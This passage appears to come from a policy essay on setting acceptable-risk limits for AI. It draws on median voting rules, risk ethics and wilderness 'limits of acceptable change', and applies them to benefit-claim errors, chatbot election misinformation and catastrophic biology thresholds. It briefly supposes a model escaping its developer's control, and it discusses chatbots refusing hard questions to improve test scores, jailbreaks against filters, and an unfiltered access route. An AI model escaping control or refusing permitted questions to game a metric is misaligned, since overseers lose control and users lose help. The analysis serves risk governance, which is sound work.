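The developer wants a limit above 1%. If it names any number above 1%, the median stays at 1%, and naming a lower number can only reduce the median, which the developer doesn't want. For example, a claim of 0.2% would lower the median to 0.5%. The same reasoning applies in reverse to claimants and carers, and the appeals staff already have the limit they want. According to *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022), groups can't gain by lying together either. If the taxpayers and the developer both claim 50%, the median is still 1%.

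Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, identified all the rules that share this resistance to lying and meet two other conditions. They must be anonymous, so that it doesn't matter which group names which number, and efficient, so that no other limit would suit some groups better and none worse. Every such rule takes the n numbers that the groups name, adds n − 1 fixed numbers, and finds the median of the whole list:

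$$L = \mathrm{median}(x_1, \ldots, x_n, p_1, \ldots, p_{n-1})$$

Here L is the limit, each x is a group's choice, and each p is a "phantom" vote that someone fixes before the groups answer. With five groups there are four phantoms. If two are at 0% and two at 100%, they cancel out and the limit is the median of the groups' choices, 1%. If all four are at 0%, the limit is 0.1%, the strictest group's choice. If all four are at 0.5%, the limit is 0.5% unless all five groups want to move it in the same direction.

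Adopting the strictest group's limit, or the loosest group's, therefore resists exaggeration as well as taking the median does. Moulin's result rules out the mean, but it can't show which of the remaining rules is fair, and whoever places the phantom votes decides how cautious the rule will be.

The result also requires each group to have one favourite limit and to like other limits less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked. *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023) traces the idea to Duncan Black's 1948 work on voting. Such preferences are plausible for the site of a new school, which most people want near their home. Without some restriction like this, any voting rule with three or more possible outcomes either rewards lying in some cases or lets one voter decide alone.

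Preferences about AI may not have a single peak. Suppose the group that names 10% is a union of caseworkers instead of the developer. The union would like a limit either so loose that the public turns against the system or so strict that the agency has to keep plenty of staff. It likes 1% least, because at that limit the system works well enough to replace its members. Honestly answering 10% would make the median 1%, so the union does better by falsely answering 0.1%, which lowers the median to 0.5%.

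The agency can also ask for the wrong number in a survey. For example, claimants who would tolerate an error rate of 0.1% may want 0%. Moulin's result applies to the limit a group would choose after considering its drawbacks, so the agency has to explain those drawbacks before it asks.

The median resists exaggerated numbers, but a side can still move it by adding voters. If two of the developer's customers register as separate groups and also ask for 10%, the median of the seven numbers is 2%. Members of the Bob Marshall task force resented outfitters for a similar tactic. There is no neutral list of groups to use instead. Ziosi and colleagues describe a technical standard that names ten kinds of people with a stake in self-driving cars, including pedestrians, taxi drivers' unions and parking enforcers. Giving each kind one vote would count parking enforcers as much as pedestrians.

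### When one small group bears the harm

An overall limit can hide a concentration of errors in one group. If 100,000 eligible people make a claim, a 1% limit permits 1,000 wrongful refusals. If all of those refusals were among 2,000 claimants with a rare illness that hardly appears in the system's training data, half of that group would lose their benefit and the agency would still meet its limit.

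Giving them a vote would hardly help. If they joined as a sixth group and asked for 0%, the two middle limits would be 0.5% and 1%, and even 0.5% permits 500 wrongful refusals, enough to affect a quarter of them. Adopting the strictest group's limit would protect them. Weighting by exposure would also protect them, because they bear all the harm and would receive all the weight, but only if someone had already found out whom the errors affect.

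Separate limits are a more practical remedy. If the 1% limit applies to each group of claimants, the system may wrongly refuse at most 20 of the 2,000. The agency could also vary the limit by context, making it stricter for people whose only income is the benefit than for people claiming a travel pass. Schuett and colleagues surveyed experts, who favoured different risk thresholds for different kinds of harm (1.22 on a scale from −2 to 2) and opposed a single threshold for unacceptable risk (−0.67).

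However, error rates are hard to measure in small groups. In a group of 50 people, one error is a rate of 2%, so a limit of 1% would allow no errors. The agency would have to combine several years of data or accept a looser limit for groups this small. It would also need to know who belongs to each group, which may require people to disclose an illness they would rather keep private.

### May a majority impose a risk?

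The median is the choice of a majority, and majorities can vote to put other people at risk. A climber may accept a 1% chance of death to reach a summit, but a crowd has no right to vote to impose that risk on a passer-by. On this view, the crowd's size and potential gain don't matter, because the passer-by has not consented.

*How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) proposes a method for finding such cases. The analyst identifies who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who decides about it. One person can have several of these roles, so the analyst then looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. In the benefit example, claimants are exposed and may benefit from faster decisions. The developer benefits without being exposed, and would also be a decision-maker if it set the limit. The people with the rare illness face a great deal of risk, benefit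 little and decide nothing.

Nobody can require consent to every risk, though. Driving to work and heating a house with gas both put strangers in danger. If every stranger had a veto, almost all activity would have to stop. Philosophers call this the problem of paralysis. A veto over the AI system would not free claimants from risk. If caseworkers working alone wrongly refuse 3% of eligible claimants, a claimant who blocks a system with a 1% error rate leaves other claimants worse off.

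In a more workable version of the argument, people have a right to be free from imposed risk, but others can override it if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. For example, a claimant with a 1% chance of wrongful refusal may well be better off if the same system gives them a decision in a week instead of six months. A claimant with a 50% chance of wrongful refusal is not better off, no matter how much time other claimants save.

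This supports a ceiling on individual risk. For example, the agency could use the median to set the overall error rate, but also require that the rate for any identifiable group stay below 2%. A majority could then choose any limit that kept everyone's risk within the ceiling.

*Risk Ethics*, an encyclopedia article, accepts that a right may lose its force when the probability of harm is small enough, but objects that no one has proposed a credible way to set that cut-off, which is where the ceiling would go. It also argues that setting one without considering the benefits is implausible. Suppose staff can't tell who has the rare illness, so they have to recheck everyone's refusals, which delays all 100,000 decisions by two weeks. With 2,000 patients, the ceiling cuts wrongful refusals from 1,000 to 40, and the delay seems worth it. The same delay would prevent only about ten wrongful refusals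 if there were 20 patients.

The objection is right that philosophy can't supply the number, but it can't supply the other limits in the example or the standards that wilderness planners set either. The point about benefits is stronger. It suggests that the ceiling should depend on what the exposed people gain, and that an agency should be willing to reconsider it when protecting a very small group places a very heavy burden on others. But it doesn't justify having no ceiling, which would leave a small group with no protection from a majority.

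### Bargaining and compensation

Negotiation lets groups consent to a limit in a way that a formula doesn't. Claimants who chose 0.1% might accept 1% if a person reviewed every contested refusal within a week. The Bob Marshall task force negotiated its standards in this way.

If every group must agree, each has a veto, and the last to agree can demand the most. Carers might hold out for a payment unrelated to error rates. Who has to compromise also depends on whether the agency keeps using the system during negotiations. If it does, the developer has little pressure to settle. Switching the system off loses the developer money every week and returns claimants to slower decisions. An agency can reduce this pressure by setting a deadline, after which it will apply a rule announced in advance.

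Compensation is the hardest case for a rule based on consent. Suppose the agency offers each claimant $20 to accept an error rate of 2% instead of 1%. People with savings may decline, while those who can't pay this week's rent may accept, even though having a claim wrongly refused would hurt them most. They do consent, but the offer shifts risk towards the people least able to bear it.

The agency could instead pay people after an error harms them. This avoids buying consent from people in need, and it gives the agency a reason to reduce errors. At $5,000 per wrongful refusal, cutting the rate from 1% to 0.5% would save $2.5 million for every 100,000 people who qualify. But the agency can only pay victims it can find, and many people never appeal a refusal. This approach also suits lost income much better than deaths in an epidemic, because money can't restore a life.

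Philosophers disagree about whether compensation can justify a risk. Contractualists, who follow T. M. Scanlon, hold that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Some of them judge a practice by each person's prospects beforehand, so a claimant facing a 1% risk and a much shorter wait might have no reasonable objection. Others judge it by what actually happens, so the 1,000 people who lose their benefit have a strong complaint even if their odds were good. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* criticizes the first approach for what it implies about victims. An agency that looks only at prospects could accept a low enough error rate and do nothing more, while one that looks at outcomes also has to ask what it owes the people it refused.

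### Harms that cross borders

The benefit agency can at least list the people its errors affect, but a developer that releases a model in one country may help criminals attack hospitals in another, whose patients had no vote on the release. Separate national limits don't solve this problem, because if criminals can use a model from anywhere, the loosest country's limit in effect applies to everyone. The strictest-group rule would let a single government block a model that all the others wanted.

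Nuclear power is a useful comparison because reactor fallout can also cross borders. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that American operators have to show that each reactor's chance of failure is below 1 in 10,000 per year. The French threshold is ten times stricter. The International Atomic Energy Agency publishes safety standards and inspects facilities, but many of its standards are not legally binding, and it leaves detailed thresholds to national regulators. Countries have worked together on reactor safety for decades without agreeing on a single acceptable level of risk.

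This arrangement would protect people less well from AI than from nuclear reactors. A reactor stays in one place and mostly endangers its own region, so the country that sets the limit also bears much of the risk. People anywhere can copy an AI model if its developer publishes it or someone steals it. In Seoul in 2024, 27 governments and the European Union promised to develop shared risk thresholds for frontier AI, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. They would still need a rule for combining their preferred limits. Using the mean would give governments a reason to exaggerate their preferences, and any government that disliked the median could refuse to sign.

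### Who may choose the rule?

The five groups can't easily choose the rule themselves once they know each other's numbers, because they also know what limit each rule would produce. Claimants will favour the strictest group's limit, and the developer will favour the mean. The groups may find it easier to agree on a rule before anyone names a number, but someone still has to decide who takes part.

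Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, partly because companies keep much of the profit from a risky release while other people bear much of the harm. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, experts strongly agreed that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set (1.54) and that companies may play down risks to stay below them (1.44). Voters can also replace the government that oversees a regulator, and courts can strike down the regulator's decisions, as one did in the Yosemite case, but they have no such power over a company's risk tolerance.

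Regulators already set risk limits in other industries. Behrens and Özcan compared nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable risk after weighing it against the benefits. Companies must then prove they meet the limit. Because the same limit binds every competitor in a country, no company loses business by being the only one to respect it. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) likewise argues that industry can't set risk tolerances alone. It cites a 2024 survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts wanted third parties to set thresholds for intolerable risk.

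A regulator can also set two limits instead of one. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. In between, operators have to reduce the risk until further reduction would cost far more than it is worth. The benefit agency could similarly forbid error rates above 2%, require no further improvement below 0.1%, and require the developer to keep improving in between. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study supported this approach for AI (0.90). Using two limits narrows the dispute, but the groups would still argue about when an improvement costs too much.

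There are good reasons not to leave everything to a regulator. It depends on companies for much of its information, and it answers to its own country's voters, not to patients abroad. Governments also want AI for their armies and economies, so they are an affected group themselves. The experts in Schuett and colleagues' study were neutral (−0.03) about having governments set the outer bounds and companies set individual thresholds within them.

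Relying on experts wouldn't settle the matter either. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* points out that experts sometimes make mistakes, and that the chance of a mistake may be a large part of the risk for everyone else. So a claimant who doubts an official error rate of 1% isn't necessarily irrational.

The most defensible arrangement is probably for a regulator to choose the rule and the ceiling, publish its reasons, and let a panel of affected groups negotiate within those limits. The experts preferred such panels to companies or governments acting alone. A panel can find a bargain the regulator would have missed, and the ceiling protects people the panel overlooks.

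### What public input has changed

Specialists often recommend asking the public. Choi and Rogers (2025) summarise a meeting on thresholds held by the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD. The participants, who were themselves experts, wanted continuous engagement between governments, developers, academics, civil society and the public. They also warned of groupthink, since people with different expertise may prioritise different risks.

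Schuett and colleagues ran a public consultation alongside their expert survey. From late July to the start of October 2024, anyone could answer six open questions on the OECD's AI policy website. Only 45 people did, and at least three of them had also taken the expert survey. The respondents evidently already followed the subject, since together they recommended 79 publications when asked which they had found useful. Eight stressed the need to consult the public, and 12 stressed expert assessment. None of the six questions was about how much risk they would accept, so the answers could inform how thresholds are designed but not where they are set.

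The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a closed session in which 76 experts from 16 countries tried to identify unacceptable risks together. They came from governments, companies, universities and civil society, so they brought a wider range of views than any one company has, but they were all specialists.

Anthropic has gone further in consulting the public. In 2023 it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and then trained an experimental model on the results. When it released Claude 3 the following year, it said it had added a principle from this exercise, about respecting disability rights, to the model's written rules. But the participants did not vote on how dangerous a model could be before Anthropic should hold it back.

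Companies' safety frameworks give the public less of a role. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores developers on whether they consult the public or seek guidance from regulators about acceptable risk. One developer received 0% because the assessors found no evidence that it had done either. Ziosi and colleagues write that methods for involving affected people remain limited or underused, and they consider how to turn such involvement into concrete action an open problem.

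The benefit agency could make its own consultation easier to judge. Before consulting claimants, it could publish a provisional limit of, say, 1% and explain which parts of the decision were still open. Afterwards it would publish the final limit and its reasons for changing or keeping the first one. If the limit was still 1% and the reasons did not address what claimants had said, claimants would have good reason to doubt that the agency had listened.

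## Can the method set limits for common, measurable AI harms?

Chatbots often give wrong answers about how to vote. Limits of acceptable change (LAC) suits these errors better than it suits most AI harms, because anyone can check an answer against election law. Neither the developers nor the outside groups that tested their chatbots used LAC, so the case for applying it to voting information is reasoned from its use in wilderness planning, not based on a trial.

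### What the tests found

Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, reports a test of seven products before the American midterm elections of 3 November 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two features of Google Search. Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned the test from Dewey Digital, whose researchers asked the products popular questions copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about voting logistics were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example into missing a deadline. One in three of Claude's answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's.

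De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) also found wide gaps between products in an earlier test, described in *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*. In June they asked six models 15 questions about voting in each of ten states, in English and in Spanish, and compared the 1,800 answers with official sources. The answers were accurate and complete 71% of the time in English but only 55% of the time in Spanish. The models' scores in English ranged from 61% for Meta's Muse Spark to 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. In one common error, five of the six models gave Arizona's old deadline for resolving a problem with a ballot signature, which was five business days after the election rather than the current five calendar days.

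Developers have grounds to dispute the exact figures because De la Fuente and colleagues tested five of the six models through developer interfaces, which may lack the instructions, filters and election safeguards of the apps that voters use. Testers can meet this objection by using the apps, as these researchers did by hand for Muse Spark, but this takes more work.

Developers can also object that the products have changed. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced on 20 October that ChatGPT now included official voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit that compiles it with state and local election officials. The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported a similar plan for Claude five days earlier. So a test from June, or even early October, may not describe what people saw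 on Election Day. But many voters had registered or requested a postal ballot before these changes, and they used the older versions.

### Which goal should give way

Voters want a chatbot to answer their questions about voting, and they want the answers to be correct. These goals conflict because a developer could eliminate wrong answers by making its chatbot refuse every question about voting, so voters have to accept some wrong answers and some refusals.

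Refusals would deprive people of useful information. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, found that about one in eight British voters turned to chatbots around the 2024 election, and that people who used them to look up political issues learned about as much as those who used search engines. That comparison covered political issues rather than registration deadlines, where a single wrong date can keep someone from voting.

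The affected groups may well want different limits. Election officials might want no errors at all, because they have to deal with people who arrive on the wrong day. A night-shift worker with a simple question might accept a small risk of error for an immediate answer. CDT (2024), an American digital rights organisation, points out that the rules on accessible voting are even more complex and varied than other voting rules, so voters with disabilities have more at stake than most.

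Accuracy is the better choice of ultimately constraining goal. A voter whose question the chatbot refuses can usually find the answer on an official website, but a voter who follows a wrong answer may not discover the mistake until it is too late to vote. Under LAC, the chatbot would answer freely while errors stayed within the standard. If errors exceeded the standard, the developer would withhold as many answers as necessary to meet it again.

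This ranking could hurt Spanish speakers. Gardner found that 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. Only 15% of the official sources cited in Spanish answers were in Spanish, so a voter sent to the official website might be unable to read it. LAC normally sets no standard for the goal that gives way, so a developer could meet the accuracy standard by refusing mostly Spanish questions. Cole and Stankey allow standards for more than one goal if planners rank the goals. A limit on refusals in each language could rank second, so a developer could exceed it only when there was no other way to prevent wrong answers.

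### What to count

Testers have reported very different error rates, partly because they counted different things. The highest rate comes from Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), which describes a study by the company Forum AI of chatbots' answers about elections in general.

| What counts as a failure | Test | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
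| Could mislead a voter | Gardner, October | 5.9% |
| Outdated or inaccurate (English) | de la Fuente and colleagues, June | 12% |
| Outdated or wrong on a stated fact | Gardner, October | 13.9% |
| Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate (English) | de la Fuente and colleagues, June | 29% |
| At least one factual error | Forum AI, May | nearly 36% |

De la Fuente and colleagues report that 12% of answers could meaningfully mislead voters. This figure excludes incomplete answers, even though their definition of "incomplete" includes answers that are correct at their core but could still lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. Counting incomplete answers raises the figure to 29%. The choice between the two figures depends on which harms matter, so better data can't settle it.

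Counting only false statements can make a chatbot seem more useful than it is. CyberScoop reports that the rate of factual errors fell to zero for both models in repeat tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan. But ChatGPT's lists of candidates in primaries for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time, and the answers linked to a state election website less than 40% of the time.

Measuring what the developer does instead of what the voter receives is also risky. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes a test in which the company asked its models more than 600 questions about the midterms to see whether they would search the web. Sonnet 4.6 did so 95% of the time, and Anthropic concluded that users were consistently routed to up-to-date information. In the June test, the same model had web search available but gave accurate and complete answers only 64% of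 the time. The two results are compatible because the questions were different, but only the June test checked whether the answers were right. LAC's inventors wanted standards for conditions rather than for managers' actions for much the same reason.

A suitable indicator would be the share of answers that could cause someone who followed them to lose their vote, because of a false statement or a missing step. Testers would count refusals separately and would need written rules for deciding doubtful cases, as rangers do when they grade campsites.

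### Stricter standards near an election

Wilderness planners set different standards for different zones. For voting information, the zones could be periods of time. In a sample week, about 0.51% of American conversations on Claude's consumer app concerned elections or voting (Anthropic, *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms*, 2026). On Election Day, the share was more than 5% (Anthropic, *Looking back on the 2026 midterms*, 2026). If the total number of conversations and the error rate had stayed the same, about ten times as many people would have received wrong answers that day. Voters also have less time to discover a mistake as a deadline approaches.

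The standards in this table are invented to show how the method would work. The strictest standards also apply before registration deadlines, because many states require people to register weeks before they vote.

| Period | Highest acceptable share of answers that could cost a vote | Time between tests | Early trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary times | 5% | 4 weeks | 4% |
| Last three months before an election | 2% | 2 weeks | 1.4% |
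| Last two weeks before a registration deadline or election day | 1% | 1 week | 0.6% |

The early trigger leaves room for the error rate to rise before a correction takes effect. Suppose the rate can rise by 0.2 percentage points a week as courts and legislatures change the rules. If the developer tests every two weeks and a correction takes one week, the rate could rise by 0.6 points before the correction takes effect. The developer therefore has to start work on a correction at 1.4% to keep the rate below 2%.

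Cole and Stankey would reserve severe restrictions for conditions that violate a standard or clearly soon will. When the early trigger is reached, the developer might first correct the faulty answers and display a link to the official source. If errors were still clearly going to violate the standard soon, it could start withholding answers before that happened. After a violation, it would have to replace the chatbot's own answers on the affected topic with official information within, say, 24 hours, and could restore them only after a new test. The plan has to specify this response in advance, which the Selway-Bitterroot plan failed to do.

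The Democracy Works data show that such a replacement is feasible. But OpenAI and Anthropic each decided when to introduce it, and no published standard required it. De la Fuente and colleagues warn that these partnerships prioritise major national elections and do too little for primaries, local elections and votes in other years. Under LAC, the stricter standard would apply before those elections too. An outside test can also prompt a company to act without being required to. In *Large Language Models Continue To Be Unreliable Concerning Elections*, the research group AlgorithmWatch says its work on German state elections in 2024 substantially improved Copilot's safeguards.

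### How many answers to check

A perfect score on a short test proves little. If a chatbot's true error rate is p, the chance that it gives n correct answers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, provided the answers are independent. To find the highest error rate that is still plausible, statisticians commonly look for the value of p at which a perfect score would happen only 5% of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

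The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 150 answers without an error, testers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 3/150, or 2%. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 error-free answers.

One error raises the number of test answers needed to show that a chatbot meets the 2% standard from 150 to about 240. This suggests a rule for a test of 240 answers in the last three months before an election. If testers find no errors, the rate is probably below 1.3%, and the developer can carry on. If they find one, the rate is probably below 2% but may be above the early trigger, so the developer takes the milder measures. If they find two or more, the developer hasn't shown that the chatbot meets the standard, and it has to switch to official information.

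This rule is hard on developers because a chatbot with a true error rate of 1%, half the allowed rate, would fail about 69% of the time. The opposite rule would let a chatbot continue until testers had proved that its error rate was above 2%, which would take 10 errors in 240 answers. With two to nine errors, the test couldn't prove that the rate was above or below 2%, so whoever sets the burden of proof decides whether voters or the developer bear the uncertainty.

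Larger tests make this choice less important. A chatbot could make up to 12 errors in 1,000 answers and still show that its true error rate is below 2%. A chatbot with a true rate of 1% would fail this test only about 21% of the time.

The answers also have to be independent. If testers ask 15 questions ten times each and the chatbot always repeats itself, they have 15 pieces of evidence, not 150. A perfect score would then show only that the error rate is below about 20%. Errors about voting tend to occur together because one change in the law can make every answer on a topic wrong, as the Arizona deadline did. Testers should therefore draw questions at random from those that voters ask and ask each one in a new conversation.

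### How a developer could pass without improving

Developers could correct the answers to the test questions and leave similar errors elsewhere. De la Fuente and colleagues published all their questions, which lets others check their work but would also make it easy to fix only those answers.

Their results on Utah suggest how much such a test could miss. The state asks postal voters to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot, but officials can verify the signature instead if the number is missing. When the researchers asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature alternative. Of 36 answers to three other questions about postal voting, 9 mentioned the number, and only 4 of those 9 explained the alternative. A developer could pass a test by perfecting the answer to the direct question, while people who asked other questions still came away thinking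 that a missing number would invalidate their ballot.

Testers could keep half of the questions secret and compare the results. If a chatbot makes no errors on 150 public questions but 12 on 150 secret ones of similar difficulty, the developer has probably tuned it to the public list. Secret questions make it harder for a developer to challenge the testers' mistakes, so the testers could publish the questions after each round and write new ones for the next. Drawing the new questions from popular searches, as Gardner's researchers did, would also keep the test close to what voters ask.

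A developer could also improve its score by making the chatbot refuse difficult questions. If a chatbot answers 200 of 1,000 questions wrongly and then refuses those 200, its error rate falls to zero, but voters get no more correct information than before. Refusals may still be better for voters than wrong answers, but testers should publish the refusal rate beside the error rate so that readers can see how the developer reduced errors.

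### Errors that an average hides

An overall limit can leave Spanish speakers with a much higher error rate than everyone else. Suppose 95% of questions are in English and 5% are in Spanish, with error rates of 1% and 15% respectively. The overall rate is 1.7%, which meets the 2% standard. Applying the standard to each language separately would reveal the problem, just as separate limits did for the benefit claimants with a rare illness.

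The gap between languages also varied by state. In the June test, it was widest for answers about Minnesota, of which 77% were accurate and complete in English but only 50% in Spanish. A chatbot might therefore meet a national standard for Spanish and still fail Spanish speakers in one state.

But separate standards require many more answers. To show that a product's error rate is below 2% for every state in both languages, testers would need 150 error-free answers for each of the 100 combinations, or 15,000 in total. The June test included 15 answers per combination for each product, so even 15 error-free answers would have shown only that the error rate for that combination was below about 20%.

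Testers can now collect enough answers. Gardner's project had gathered 151,872 by late October, more than the 105,000 needed to test seven products. Checking the answers is harder. For the June test, researchers had to compile the correct answer to every question from official sources, and seven analysts then graded the responses with an AI model's help. Testers with less money could focus on states that have recently changed their rules. They could also combine similar states, although the combined figure might again hide a problem in one of them.

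Language and location don't identify everyone at risk. A voter who uses a wheelchair may ask for the nearest polling place in the same words as anyone else and receive the correct address of a building with no step-free entrance. Testers would need to work with disabled voters to write questions that reveal such failures.

### When the model or the law changes

A test result applies only to the version of the chatbot that was tested. Developers may replace the chatbot's model or change how it searches between tests, and either change could make its answers better or worse. Testers therefore can't combine 75 error-free answers from before an update with 75 from after it to show that the new version has an error rate below 2%.

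States United's *AI and Elections* notes that election rules vary across 50 states and thousands of local jurisdictions, and that details such as deadlines and polling places change with every election. A chatbot can therefore become less accurate even if its developer changes nothing. A workable plan would require a new test after every major update, and a shorter one whenever a state changes a rule that voters commonly ask about. Until the chatbot passes, it would show only official information on that topic.

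Wilderness managers had an easier task because campsites wear out gradually, and a survey every few years can detect most of the damage. A software update, however, could raise an AI system's error rate overnight. The early trigger depends on an estimate of how fast errors can increase, so it can't protect against an update that nobody tests before release.

### Which other harms fit

LAC suits AI harms that are frequent, observable and reversible. Testers can measure the rate of a frequent harm with a few hundred trials, different people can agree on whether an observable harm has occurred, and a standard can allow some cases of a reversible harm without causing anyone permanent loss. Wrong answers about voting are only partly reversible because correcting an answer doesn't restore a missed vote, which is another reason for stricter standards near an election.

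Errors about library opening hours or the documents needed for a driving licence meet all three conditions, as do unnecessary refusals of harmless requests. Wrongful refusals of a disability benefit can meet them if claimants can appeal quickly and receive back payments, but not if they lose their home while waiting for the appeal.

Medical advice fits the method less well. People often ask for it, but doctors may disagree about the right answer, and a patient can die from a wrong one. A standard could still limit errors about facts such as the maximum dose of a common painkiller, where testers can check the number.

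The method fails on other harms for different reasons. The erosion of public trust is hard to attribute to AI because there is no unaffected society to compare with. Discrimination can be frequent and measurable, but any limit above zero would permit some violations of people's rights. Rare catastrophes can't be measured this way. Showing that fewer than one use in a million leads to disaster would take about 3 million independent trials without a disaster, and testers could not safely run them under real conditions.

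## Can the method set red lines for rare catastrophic harms?

Under limits of acceptable change (LAC), managers allow conditions to worsen until they reach a set standard. This is safe when managers can see damage building up and repair most of it. Rangers who let a campsite grow too large can close it and wait for the plants to return. If criminals used an AI model to start an epidemic, or a model escaped its developer's control, there might be no gradual decline to measure beforehand and no recovery afterwards, so a developer can't find the limit for such events by letting conditions worsen towards it.

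### Where the method's conditions fail

Cole and Stankey considered the method unnecessary where one goal allows no compromise, and few people would negotiate over how many man-made epidemics to accept per century. But people do disagree about how large a chance of one to accept. In Noetel's survey, for example, half of the Australians refused a 1% risk of catastrophe even in return for great benefits. Any compromise would therefore be about probability, as with the indicators of fire risk that McCool and Cole proposed. Fire managers can estimate their risk from many past fires, but developers have no past AI-made epidemics from which to estimate theirs.

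AI also changes faster than the method was designed for. The managers of Imagination Peaks planned to survey campsites every three to five years, whereas Anthropic had to judge the biological risk of at least four new models between June and November 2026.

No single manager controls access to AI, either. Park rangers can turn visitors away when nothing else meets a standard, but a developer can restrict access to a model only while it stays on computers the developer controls. AISI found that two recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the best closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If biology followed the same pattern, which AISI's comparison doesn't establish, a company that withheld a dangerous ability would delay its spread by about half a year. Hospitals and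 laboratories could use that time to prepare. After that, nobody could restore the limit, because downloaded models can't be recalled.

### Putting the standard on a precursor

The main way to make the method work for catastrophes is to set the standard on a precursor, something measurable that comes before the catastrophe. One candidate is a capability, such as the ability to correct a novice's mistakes in a laboratory. Another is the strength of a safeguard, measured for example by the share of forbidden requests that get past a model's filters. Unlike catastrophes, these precursors meet the method's conditions, because testers can measure them without hurting anyone, and a developer that finds a weak filter can fix it and test again.

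Someone still has to connect the precursor to the harm. Koessler and colleagues suggest starting with a risk threshold and working backwards through a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to an injury. Suppose a regulator accepts at most a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of an attack by one route. Suppose also that ten groups a year ask a model for the missing instructions, and that a group that gets them has a 1 in 500 chance of carrying out the attack. If the filters fail against a share *f* of the groups, the yearly risk is about 10 × *f* ÷ 500. To stay within the regulator's limit, the filters can fail against at most 0.5% of groups.

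| Chance that a group with the instructions succeeds | Highest acceptable failure rate for the filters |
|---|---|
| 1 in 5,000 | 5% |
| 1 in 500 | 0.5% |
| 1 in 50 | 0.05% |

Testers can estimate the filters' failure rate, but the left-hand column depends on expert judgment. If experts' estimates differ by a factor of ten, the standards they would recommend also differ by a factor of ten. A standard for precursors is easier to monitor than one for catastrophes, but it is no more certain than the risk model used to set it.

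A safety margin can absorb some of this uncertainty. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the company temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, while trying to reduce the number of harmless requests its filters blocked. A wider margin burdens legitimate users because the filters block more of their harmless requests.

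A safeguard standard also has to include a way to measure whether the safeguard is working. Anthropic first deployed models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that these filters did not run on conversations with the contractors who gave feedback on its models until April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access, and many of the vendors that hired them could not have screened out someone seeking a known weapon. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the filters and the logs that would have revealed the gap.

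Anthropic later had another model review the conversations, and it flagged 1,197 as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the model's defences, and 62 came from other sources. The lapse may have done no harm, but anyone who checked only whether Anthropic had installed the filters would have found nothing wrong for eleven months. A better check would send forbidden requests through every route into the model, including the contractors' route, and count how many the filters stop.

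### Anthropic's biology threshold in November 2026

Anthropic released its most capable public model in two versions on 9 November. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while Mythos has looser safeguards and organisations have to apply for it. The company judged that the model had not reached Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches that threshold if it can replace the scarce specialists a well-resourced team would otherwise need.

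Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews AI companies' safety documents, agreed with the judgment but doubted the method. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise with scenarios about rare earths and bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, 13 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the participants' work without it would take 15 working days. The estimate for Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier, was 8.4 days. However, no report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how original its ideas were.

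Mowshowitz asked what number would have triggered the threshold. Without a set number, each model can be somewhat better than the last and still fall short of the threshold. At some point, someone will find a way around the models' remaining weaknesses, and Mowshowitz was not convinced that this kind of testing would detect the change in advance.

The earlier rule for setting a margin is hard to apply when capabilities might jump suddenly. Suppose Anthropic had decided that unacceptable danger begins when a model saves a team 30 working days. The estimated saving rose by 6.6 days in seven weeks, or about 4 days a month. If the company tested every two months and needed a month to respond, it would have to act at about 17 days, and Mythos 5.2 would pass. If the saving could grow twice as fast, the company would have to act at 5 days, and Opus 5.5 would already have failed. If the next model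 might overcome several weaknesses at once, the company can't tell from past growth whether to act at 17 days or 5. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges, in its assessment of misaligned models, that capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

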